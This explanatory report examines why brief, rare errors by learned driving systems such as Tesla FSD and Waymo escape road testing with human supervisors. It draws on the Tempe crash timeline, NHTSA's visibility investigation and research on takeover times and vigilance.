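# Rare split-second failures in driving AI and why road testing misses them

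## Driving AI and how it is tested on the road

A learned driving system is software that drives a car and learns its behaviour largely from data rather than following rules written by programmers. Such software now steers private cars while their owners watch the road, and it drives taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It can drive well for a long time and then make a dangerous error that leaves a second or two to react. Manufacturers, independent testers and regulators try to find these errors before someone is hurt, and they do much of this testing on ordinary roads, with a person in the car ready to take over.

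### From sensor data to steering

Engineers usually split driving into four tasks. Perception identifies what is around the car using cameras and, on some cars, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes. The software repeats these steps many times a second with new sensor data.

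Suppose a cyclist is riding past a row of parked cars. Perception locates the cyclist 25 metres ahead, prediction forecasts that the cyclist will swing out around an open door, planning sets the car to slow down and stay behind, and control applies the brakes. If a van then hides the cyclist for half a second and the perception software loses track of them, the plan for that half-second may run straight through the space the cyclist is about to enter. A later round may correct the plan in time, so that the people in the car notice a slight hesitation at most, or it may correct the plan too late.

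In a modular system, separate programs do these jobs and pass on their results in a form that people can read, such as a box around each vehicle and a line for its expected path. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, say this design makes faults easier to trace and parts easier to replace. They say many developers have moved away from it because traffic produces an effectively unlimited variety of situations, and engineers can spend years adding rules for the rare ones. A survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), finds that the modules may also fit together poorly. A perception program may do well on a detection score that has little to do with planning, and a prediction program may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

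An end-to-end driving system uses one trained network to turn input from cameras or other sensors into a planned path or control commands. Engineers train the whole network together, so a poor final manoeuvre leads to adjustments throughout, including in the layers that process camera images. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training commonly starts with imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. This produces smooth, familiar behaviour in common situations but leaves gaps where the recordings contain few examples. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to target rare and dangerous situations. The software tries out actions, often in simulation, and a numerical reward favours those that end safely. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this phase could help the software exceed human standards, though they concede that poorly designed rewards and unrealistic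 simulation can limit the gains on real roads.

End-to-end driving systems are harder for testers to inspect than modular ones. When a modular car brakes for no reason, an engineer can check the log for a falsely detected object. A pure end-to-end network takes in images and produces a path, with little in between that a person can inspect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, argue that this opacity makes failures unpredictable, so they occur in routine driving as well as in strange situations. They cite research in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving also happens in ordinary conditions, so the figure doesn't show that an ordinary mile is riskier than an unusual one, but it does show that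 a tester who looks only for unusual hazards will miss many failures.

The labels are used more loosely than these definitions suggest. The survey calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term, because many systems described that way keep a good deal of internal structure. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at the robotaxi company Waymo, said that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Yet Waymo also uses large trained networks. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), its model also produces explicit lists of objects and road elements, which other software can check while the car is moving. A separate validation layer then compares each proposed path with physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's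 self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the two companies' designs as much closer than their public quarrel would suggest.

Waymo uses a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic at a crash site. That model is too slow to control the car in real time, so a faster component handles immediate reactions.

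### Who is responsible for the driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2, or supervised, system steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A Level 4, or driverless, system drives within set limits, such as certain districts or weather, and needs no human to take over. Its passengers have no driving duties, and the company that runs the service is responsible for the driving.

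A level describes how driving duties are divided and is a poor guide to technical skill. Tesla stresses this in *Article 39*, the safety evidence it assembled for European regulators, citing the SAE standard's statement that a level expresses the design intention for a feature. Closely related software can therefore have different levels. Tesla, for example, sells its system to car owners at Level 2 and uses the same end-to-end design in its robotaxis.

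The division of duties also determines what a safety record measures. If a supervised car heads for a parked lorry and the driver brakes in time, no collision is recorded, so the record reflects the combined performance of the software and the driver. Without the driver, the same error may cause a crash unless another part of the system stops the car.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the main example of a supervised system. It relies on eight cameras, and since version 12, released in 2024, a single neural network has handled everything from the camera input to the controls. Tesla tells owners in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that the feature does not make the car autonomous or replace them as drivers. FSD had more than 1.7 million active subscriptions in November 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions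 about safety* (2026). In October 2026, Tesla offered it in 17 markets, ten of them in Europe, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the main example of a driverless system. Its cars combine cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, and by August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week when it served about ten cities, as Oh reported in *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Its fleet later grew to around 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*.

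Tesla's public counter for FSD passed 18 billion miles in November 2026, about 7.2 billion of them in cities, but Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* points out that these were supervised miles and that the total combines years of old software with current versions. Tesla counts its robotaxis separately. On December 2, 2026, it announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that figure included supervised miles. It probably did, because eight days earlier the robotaxi counter that Amar Ujala describes as covering rides without a safety monitor had only just passed 6 million.

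### The usual order of testing

Developers generally test first in simulation, then on a closed track, then on public roads with a test driver, and finally on public roads with no driver. A test driver is someone the developer or tester pays to watch the system on the road and stop it when needed. When this person sits on the passenger side, they are called a safety monitor. A takeover is the moment when a person takes control from the system, though many sources call it an "intervention" or "disengagement".

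Simulation lets engineers try situations that would be too dangerous or too unusual to arrange with real cars, such as a vehicle that cuts across three lanes of a motorway. The simplest version replays a recorded drive, but the recorded traffic cannot react to the simulated car. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the car behind it continues as recorded, and the replay may show a collision that a real driver would have avoided. In closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts to the simulated car. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles and uses a separate program, which it calls the Critic, to pick out bad driving in them. Simulation at this scale can reveal errors that no road test would reach in a reasonable time. However, the results depend on how accurate the simulated world is, and Liu and colleagues note how hard it is to model both physical surroundings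 and human behaviour accurately enough.

Closed-track tests use the actual car, with its real cameras, brakes and tyres. Tesla's track tests include emergency braking and collision avoidance on private property, with trained safety drivers. Engineers can repeat a staged hazard under nearly the same conditions to find out whether the car handles it reliably. Liu and colleagues propose a structured form of such testing, modelled on the human driving test, in which the car must show basic skills, such as following another vehicle or responding to one that cuts in, at several levels of difficulty. Because track tests include only hazards that someone has thought of beforehand, a pass doesn't show whether the car can handle unknown ones.

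Testing on public roads exposes the car to situations nobody scripted, such as odd junctions, low sun, or a delivery driver who reverses without looking. It also shows how other people respond to the car, such as a driver behind who did not expect it to brake. The test driver makes this stage acceptable but also makes its results harder to interpret. When the driver takes over, nobody sees whether the software would have recovered by itself, and a dangerous moment may pass unnoticed if the driver does not take over.

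Tesla employs test drivers (its European submission includes a fleet with engineering drivers), but owners do most of the supervising, and they have no test plan to follow. Their takeovers can still be useful. Nebot and Berrio Perez list such corrections among the signals a large driving network can learn from without anyone labelling every frame of video.

Driverless operation shows how the software copes when it has to get out of trouble alone. Waymo insists that no other experience can replace it, because human supervisors and simulations may remove difficulties that a driverless car would have to resolve. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells driverless rides, but the argument is plausible. When a cautious test driver takes over early, the test doesn't show how the software would have handled the next half-minute. The drawback of driverless operation is that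 any error puts passengers and bystanders at risk. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 case in San Francisco in which a robotaxi from the company Cruise hit a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet.

Companies limit this exposure by starting small. In Austin, Waymo opened its service in a restricted area in March 2025 and widened it as results came in. Tesla followed in June with a small fleet and a safety monitor in the passenger seat. The stages continue after cars run driverless, because engineers turn awkward moments from the road into new training data and simulated tests, and each new version of the software needs its own evidence.

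### Errors too brief to catch and errors too rare to meet

In September 2024, AMCI Testing (2024), an independent automotive research firm, reported on more than 1,000 miles of driving with FSD versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3. Its director, Guy Mangiamele, admired much about the software but warned that its apparent infallibility in the first few minutes breeds complacency. He said the most critical errors were "split-second events" that even professional test drivers had to concentrate to catch. This was his judgement, and AMCI published no timings. Tesla has long since replaced the software he tested (version 15 was out by November 2026), but his point about how hard such errors are to catch is much less dated.

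In the rest of this report, a split-second failure is an error that leaves a person about two seconds or less between its first visible sign and the last moment to prevent harm. In two seconds, a car travels 88 feet at 30 miles an hour and about 190 feet at 65. In that time, the test driver has to see that something is wrong, decide that the software will not correct it, and act. A driver who is checking a mirror when the error appears may lose most of that time.

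Mangiamele also said that FSD might handle the same junction or stretch of road many times and then inexplicably fail there on the next attempt. A tester can drive through ten times without discovering such a fault, and quick reflexes don't help because nothing has gone wrong yet. Liu and colleagues estimate that collecting enough safety-critical events for a meaningful evaluation would take billions of miles, which they consider impractical even in simulation unless engineers make the dangerous events more frequent. As the software improves, testers must drive further to encounter each remaining error.

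Closer attention helps a test driver notice brief errors, while more miles make rare errors more likely to occur during the test. Suppose an error occurs on average once in 100,000 miles and a test covers 1,000 miles. The chance that the error occurs during the test is about one in 100. If the driver notices only half of such errors, the chance of discovering it is about one in 200. Perfect attention would raise that chance only to about one in 100, whereas ten times the mileage with the same driver would raise it to about one in 20.

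## Identifying the failures to look for

The kind of failure determines whether a tester should watch more closely or drive further, so the tester has to describe the failure before searching for it. "Brief" is a poor description because people use it for three different lengths of time.

### What "brief" can mean

"Split-second" can describe how long a fault lasts inside the software. If a system updates its picture of the road 20 times a second and loses a cyclist for three updates, the fault lasts 0.15 seconds. It can also describe how long a sign of danger stays in view, such as the half-second in which a child is visible before running behind a parked van. The third meaning, the time left to act, is the only one used in the definition of a split-second failure.

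One of these can be short while the others are long. A driver who glimpses the child may have three seconds to slow down before the child comes out from behind the van, while a driver who misses the glimpse has almost no time. If the system loses track of a cyclist for three updates, the steering may only twitch. Even an error that alarms everyone in the car may do little damage. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

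A fault can also last a long time and still leave the driver only about two seconds to react. Suppose low sun blinds a car's forward camera for a full minute on an open motorway. The car holds its lane and speed, so nothing looks wrong. Then a stationary queue comes into view. At 65 mph, firm but ordinary braking (3.5 m/s²) has to begin about 120 metres from the queue. The driver can see the queue before that, but has no reason yet to think the software has missed it. The first sign comes when the car passes the 120-metre point without slowing. Hard braking (7 m/s²) needs 60 metres, which leaves the driver the other 60 metres, or about two seconds, to notice and press the pedal.

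### Two time budgets

At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels about 44 metres before it starts braking. Hard braking takes another 60 metres, so the car needs roughly 104 metres to stop. The 1.5 seconds is an assumption, and an inattentive driver may need longer.

Sideways errors leave much less time. Take a car that suddenly steers towards a neighbour one metre away, with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². The distance it drifts is half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time:

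x = ½at², so t = √(2x/a) = √(2 × 1 / 2) = 1 second.

After 0.3 seconds the car has moved only 9 centimetres sideways, which a person could easily mistake for ordinary wandering within the lane. After half a second it has moved 25 centimetres. The driver has to start correcting before the full second is up, because the car keeps drifting until its sideways speed is cancelled. If the driver steers back just as strongly, the car drifts as far again before it stops moving sideways, so the correction has to start by the time the car has moved half a metre, about 0.7 seconds after the swerve begins. Steering back twice as strongly extends that limit only to about 0.8 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would respond half a second after the collision.

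The time before the cars touch grows with the square root of the gap between them, so doubling the gap does not double the time. With a two-metre gap, they touch after 1.4 seconds. A driver who is worried about the software can gain time when approaching a queue by braking early, but to guard against a sudden swerve into the next lane, the driver would have to keep away from the neighbouring car beforehand.

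### How the errors arise

**Lost motion history.** Driving software usually works out where an object is heading by matching it across successive updates. If a pedestrian is 14 centimetres further across the road after a tenth of a second, she is walking at 1.4 metres per second. The matching can fail if a van hides her for a moment or the software reclassifies her as a different kind of object. The software may then start a new record with one position and no motion, and forecast that she will stay where she is even though she is walking into the road. It can calculate her speed again after a few more updates, unless the matching fails again and the record is lost. If these failures follow each other quickly enough, the software can detect her the whole time and never forecast that she will cross.

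When a modular system briefly loses track of an object, engineers can find the lapse in the log as several short tracks instead of one long one. An end-to-end network may track motion in unlabelled internal values, in which case the lapse shows up only as an odd path. Engineers can also deliberately delete an object from a few frames (a form of fault injection) to see whether the plan changes.

**Switching between plausible paths.** Many planners score several candidate paths in each cycle and choose the best. Suppose a motorway splits around a crash barrier and both branches lead to the destination in about the same time. The two paths have nearly equal scores, so a slight change in the sensor data can change which one scores higher. If the choice flips every few tenths of a second, the car steers a little left, then a little right, and on average continues towards the barrier.

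At a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², a car takes two seconds to move two metres sideways and straighten up again. The planner can therefore switch back and forth between branches without harm until the barrier is two seconds away. After that, the car can't reach either branch without steering more sharply, and the only earlier sign of the problem may have been a slight wobble.

Engineers can make a planner steadier by requiring a new path to beat the current one by some margin, but too much steadiness is also dangerous. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) describes how FSD had already begun to cross a junction when another driver ran the stop sign. The car abandoned its plan and braked hard mid-junction, and the other car passed in front of it. A planner that had stuck to its first decision would have driven on. The owner said they would have crashed if driving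 manually. Tesla chose to publicise this clip, so it doesn't show how often such changes of plan go well.

**A small difference in the input** can produce the pattern that Mangiamele reported from AMCI's tests, in which a car handles a junction many times and then fails there. For example, software might turn left across traffic whenever it estimates the gap to the next oncoming car at six seconds or more. If the real gap at one junction is usually 5.5 seconds, the car should wait. But the estimate varies a little with the light, the angle of the car and the dirt on the lens. If those errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the estimate reaches six seconds and the car pulls out on about one approach in 160.

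A tester who drove the junction 50 times would probably see 50 correct decisions. A person in the car couldn't tell the failing approach from the others, since the traffic is the same and the light is only slightly different. Liu and colleagues call the behaviour of deep-learning systems inherently nondeterministic and argue that testers should estimate probabilities of failure as well as check set scenarios. However, a trained network will often give the same output for exactly the same input. On a road the input never repeats exactly, which is enough to make even a repeatable program look erratic.

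**The system may recognise poor visibility too late.** Cameras can lose range in fog, dust or glare while the software still produces a path that looks reliable. The system must also detect that its view has deteriorated, early enough to slow the car or to alert the driver and leave them time to look up and respond. If the detector reacts to every patch of haze, the car will brake and sound alarms for no reason, and people will learn to ignore the alarms. Requiring stronger evidence reduces these false alarms but delays the warning.

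### The Tempe crash, second by second

The best-documented example of lost motion history is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was a modified Volvo with one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its reconstruction in 2019.

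| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; label: vehicle, not on the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her as a new object; label: other, forecast to stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Label: vehicle, forecast to stay still | Still looking down |
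| 3.9 | Label: vehicle, forecast to travel along the lane to the left | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and other; forecast alternates too | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Label: bicycle, forecast to stay still | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Label: bicycle, forecast to travel along the lane to the left | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Label: other, still, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer right around her | Still looking down |
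| 1.2 | Label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; the steering plan no longer works; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever her label changed. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Neither rule predicted a person walking across the road in front of the car. The software might have predicted a crossing if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians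 crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers deliberately held back braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the car still could not avoid the crash within those limits after the second had passed, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

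That second mattered a great deal. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. It was travelling at 43 mph when the hold began, and would have needed about 21 metres to stop at that rate. Based on the recorded speeds, it was then about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Instant full braking might just have stopped it in time, but brakes need a moment to build up pressure, so a slow impact is more likely. When the hold ended, the car was less than four metres from her, and it hit her at 39 mph.

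Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car's factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

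Whether this was a split-second failure for a person depends on how early the pedestrian was visible. She appears on the dashcam video only about two seconds before impact. At the car's speed, full braking had to begin roughly 1.1 seconds before impact, so a driver with only the video's view would have had less than a second to decide. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably further than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

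The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance began before the radar first detected the pedestrian and lasted for almost all of the time she had to act. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators. It listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing among the contributing factors.

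After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's motion history when the label changed, and allowed it to brake as hard as its limits permitted even when it could not prevent the collision. The Tempe timeline remains useful, although it does not describe how current systems work, because few developers have had to publish such a detailed record of a failure and several of the contributing factors do not depend on 2018 technology. For example, engineers still have to decide how much evidence should trigger hard braking, and test drivers still look away from the road.

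### Late warnings in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is currently investigating the warnings that Tesla's FSD gives drivers. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed that stage in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed crashes beyond the original four. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

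These cases match the motorway example of the blinded camera. Glare or fog can last for minutes, yet a late alert may leave the driver only a second or two to react. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA added that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities. It also asked Tesla for the figures a time budget requires: how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert the system disengages.

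Suppose recognition and the alert together take one second and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond. At 65 mph the car travels 73 metres in that time and needs another 60 to stop. If the fog hides everything beyond 100 metres, a driver who responds as expected will still hit a stationary vehicle. To stop in time, the car would have to slow down before anything appeared in its path.

The type of alert also matters. NHTSA asked Tesla why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked for details of any change meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including whether it had made FSD miss more real hazards. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they added the one-second hold.

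Tesla began work on an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. That is a weak result, because the update might not have prevented even those three, and the estimate excludes the other six. Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated system or which cars had it.

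The count of nine crashes among millions of cars isn't reliable enough to calculate a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from searching uniformly for relevant crashes, and investigators believe this could have led to under-reporting. Reuters reported in March that the agency was examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

NHTSA (2026) then opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to examine whether FSD can detect its degraded state and alert the driver with enough time to respond. The agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) highlighted the July letter's demand for records related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek connected the demand to Tesla's decision to remove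 radar from its cars, which left FSD dependent on cameras.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA gave it more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in mid-October, still listed the case as an engineering analysis and listed no resulting recall.

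The software has changed since the fatal crash. Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 in November 2026. In release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla said that the new version improved the critical intervention rate 25-fold. The notes give no separate figure for fog, dust or glare, so a tester still has to check those conditions on the new version.

### Whether the worst errors are brief

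Mangiamele's view that FSD's most critical errors were split-second events came from professional test drivers who were paying close attention. Such drivers correct a slow error, like a gradual drift towards a kerb, long before anyone would call the situation critical, so the errors that still frighten them are mostly fast ones. But a slow error can also kill a driver who is reading a message or falling asleep.

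Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths that seem to have followed a stop in traffic rather than a split-second swerve. On October 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, where a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. On October 31, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both drivers died. Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with the regulator. In them, Tesla gave each car's speed as zero and confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged.

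If either car slowed from 65 mph, even a hard stop would have taken more than four seconds, and gentle braking would have taken much longer. An alert driver could normally press the accelerator in that time, but might have had less time to prevent a crash because the danger from behind begins as soon as the car slows. Popa reports that Tesla redacted the crash narratives and the software versions, and the public record doesn't explain why the cars stopped. The cause may have been a false detection, or the system may have halted a car on purpose because its driver had stopped responding. In the second case, the main concern would be where the system chose to stop.

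The Digital Trends article was prompted by a crash in Fairfield, California, on October 13, 2026. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. The evidence has a similar gap, because investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact. If the driver's account is right, this error also probably unfolded over several seconds, while he was asleep.

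The claim that the worst errors are brief holds up best for errors that an attentive driver can't correct. A search limited to sudden swerves and late braking would miss a car that slows smoothly to a halt in a fast lane. The distinction between brief and slower errors matters much less for a driverless car, because it has no driver to use the extra seconds.

### Rare failures in ordinary scenes

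Rare failures can happen in ordinary scenes. Over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen in ordinary conditions, according to a figure that Liu and colleagues cite from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024, *Nature Communications*).

Such a share reveals little about the risk of each mile. For example, if unusual scenes accounted for 1% of miles and 10% of crashes, an unusual mile would be about 11 times as dangerous as an ordinary one, even though 90% of crashes would happen in ordinary scenes. A tester who wants to find failures quickly therefore has good reason to seek out the unusual miles first.

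A crash involving an automated car may also have little to do with its software. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded with its test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, 33 involved another vehicle hitting Uber's, mostly from behind. Some of these collisions may have followed odd braking by the test car, but others probably happened because the other driver wasn't paying attention. A high share of crashes in ordinary conditions is therefore weaker evidence about software failures than it first appears.

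Individual cases suggest that failures can occur in ordinary conditions. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common. In the Tempe crash, the road was dry, the street lights were on, and the car was travelling at about the speed limit. A count three months later found 66 pedestrians on that stretch in one day, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

Uber's fleet had already driven the same route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. The design had no proper way to handle a person crossing away from a crosswalk. This weakness was consistent rather than random, so a single staged crossing on a closed track, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, might have exposed it. By contrast, a single staged run at the imaginary junction with the 5.5-second gap would almost certainly end in a correct decision. The tester would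 have to repeat it hundreds of times, with small changes in light and position, to have a good chance of seeing the car pull out.

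## What a test driver can notice and stop

In a split-second failure, a test driver has to see the danger, recognise that the software is handling it wrongly, decide what to do, act, and bring the car back under control. Researchers have timed most of these steps and studied how well people keep watching when almost nothing goes wrong. The results on attention are more worrying than the reaction times.

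### The steps of a takeover

Seeing the danger is the quickest part of a test driver's response. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) describes earlier work in which people watching very short dashboard-camera clips needed, on average, about 0.23 seconds of video to detect a hazard reliably. Test drivers may need longer, because those viewers were looking straight at the screen and knew that a hazard might appear.

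Recognising that the software has missed a hazard is harder, as the motorway queue example showed. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, looked for what prompts people to step in. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver assistance on real roads. They used a subset to model how people brake behind another vehicle after taking over. They then compared the assisted car's approach over the previous second with the model's prediction.

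Their measure was the closing speed divided by the gap, which reflects how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20% for each 0.01 per second by which the car exceeded the human pattern. At a gap of 20 metres, 0.01 per second is only 0.2 metres per second of extra closing speed, so drivers may respond to quite small departures from how a person would brake. However, the measure only slightly improved the model's ability to predict takeovers, and it does not apply to a sudden swerve.

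The best figures for professional test drivers come from California, which requires companies to report takeovers during testing. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) covers reports from September 2014 to November 2015. After a system failure, test drivers took over in an average of 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a later analysis of 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, where average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

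California's rule measures reaction time from when the car alerts the driver, so these times leave out the time needed to see a problem and most of the time needed to recognise it. When the car fails without an alert, the driver has to do both without help. The averages also don't show how many responses were slow. The standard deviation was 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 at Mercedes-Benz. If the times follow a log-normal distribution (a common shape for reaction times, with a long tail of slow ones), about 4% of Google's responses and 8% of Mercedes-Benz's took more than two seconds.

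Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. They measured take-over time from an alert or a critical event to the driver's first response. The mean was 2.72 seconds overall, 2.14 seconds with supervised systems and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. The average participant in an urgent situation would therefore respond slightly too late to a split-second failure.

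That comparison is a little unfair to the drivers, because "urgent" included scenarios with up to eight seconds before a collision, and people respond faster when they have less time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, the mean response time was 3.04 seconds when drivers had seven seconds available and 1.14 when they had three. Participants were also a full second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with an alert than without one, and 1.33 seconds slower when holding a phone or other device. A trained test driver with empty hands should therefore respond faster than average, but by a smaller margin if the failure triggers no alert.

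The danger often grows after the driver has acted. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. They tracked the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The median time for the conflict to end was about 2.1 seconds.

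Time to collision can keep falling even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of two seconds. If the driver brakes so that the closing speed drops by 3 metres per second every second, the gap stops shrinking at 3.3 metres. The time to collision first falls to about 1.5 seconds, because the gap shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed. A tester who records only the moment of the takeover would miss how close the two vehicles came.

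### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, when the British military wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face in small, regular steps and press a key when it occasionally made a double step. The share of double steps they missed rose by about 10 percentage points from the first half-hour to the second. Later researchers found that people also do worse when the signals come less often.

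Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, argued that supervising an automated car is the same kind of task and tested the idea in a simulator. New Atlas reported that in a follow-up study, drivers' accuracy at detecting hazards fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes. DeLucia thought the most likely explanation was complacency, meaning that people get used to the car driving itself and stop checking it.

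Besides time on the task, the rarity of hazards also affects detection, even when people are looking directly at the road. Kosovicheva and colleagues showed this using clips lasting a third of a second. Participants pressed a key to report whether each clip contained a hazard that would require a response. The same people missed hazards at more than twice the rate in a session where 20 of 500 clips contained one as in a session where 220 of 440 did. The effect persisted when hazards appeared in 1% of clips, and telling participants about the effect beforehand did not reduce it.

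Participants could still tell dangerous clips from safe ones about as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence to report a hazard. People who see a long run of harmless scenes learn that "no hazard" is usually the right answer. A test driver learns the same thing each time a worrying moment turns out to be harmless.

People miss even highly dangerous hazards more often when they are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the experimental results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. In the main experiment, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. Even in the most dangerous quarter, people missed at least twice as many hazards when these were rare. When participants could correct a mistaken key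 press, the increase for that quarter shrank to 6 points and was no longer statistically clear. Some of the misses were therefore slips of the finger, but a driver who hits the wrong pedal may not have time to correct the mistake.

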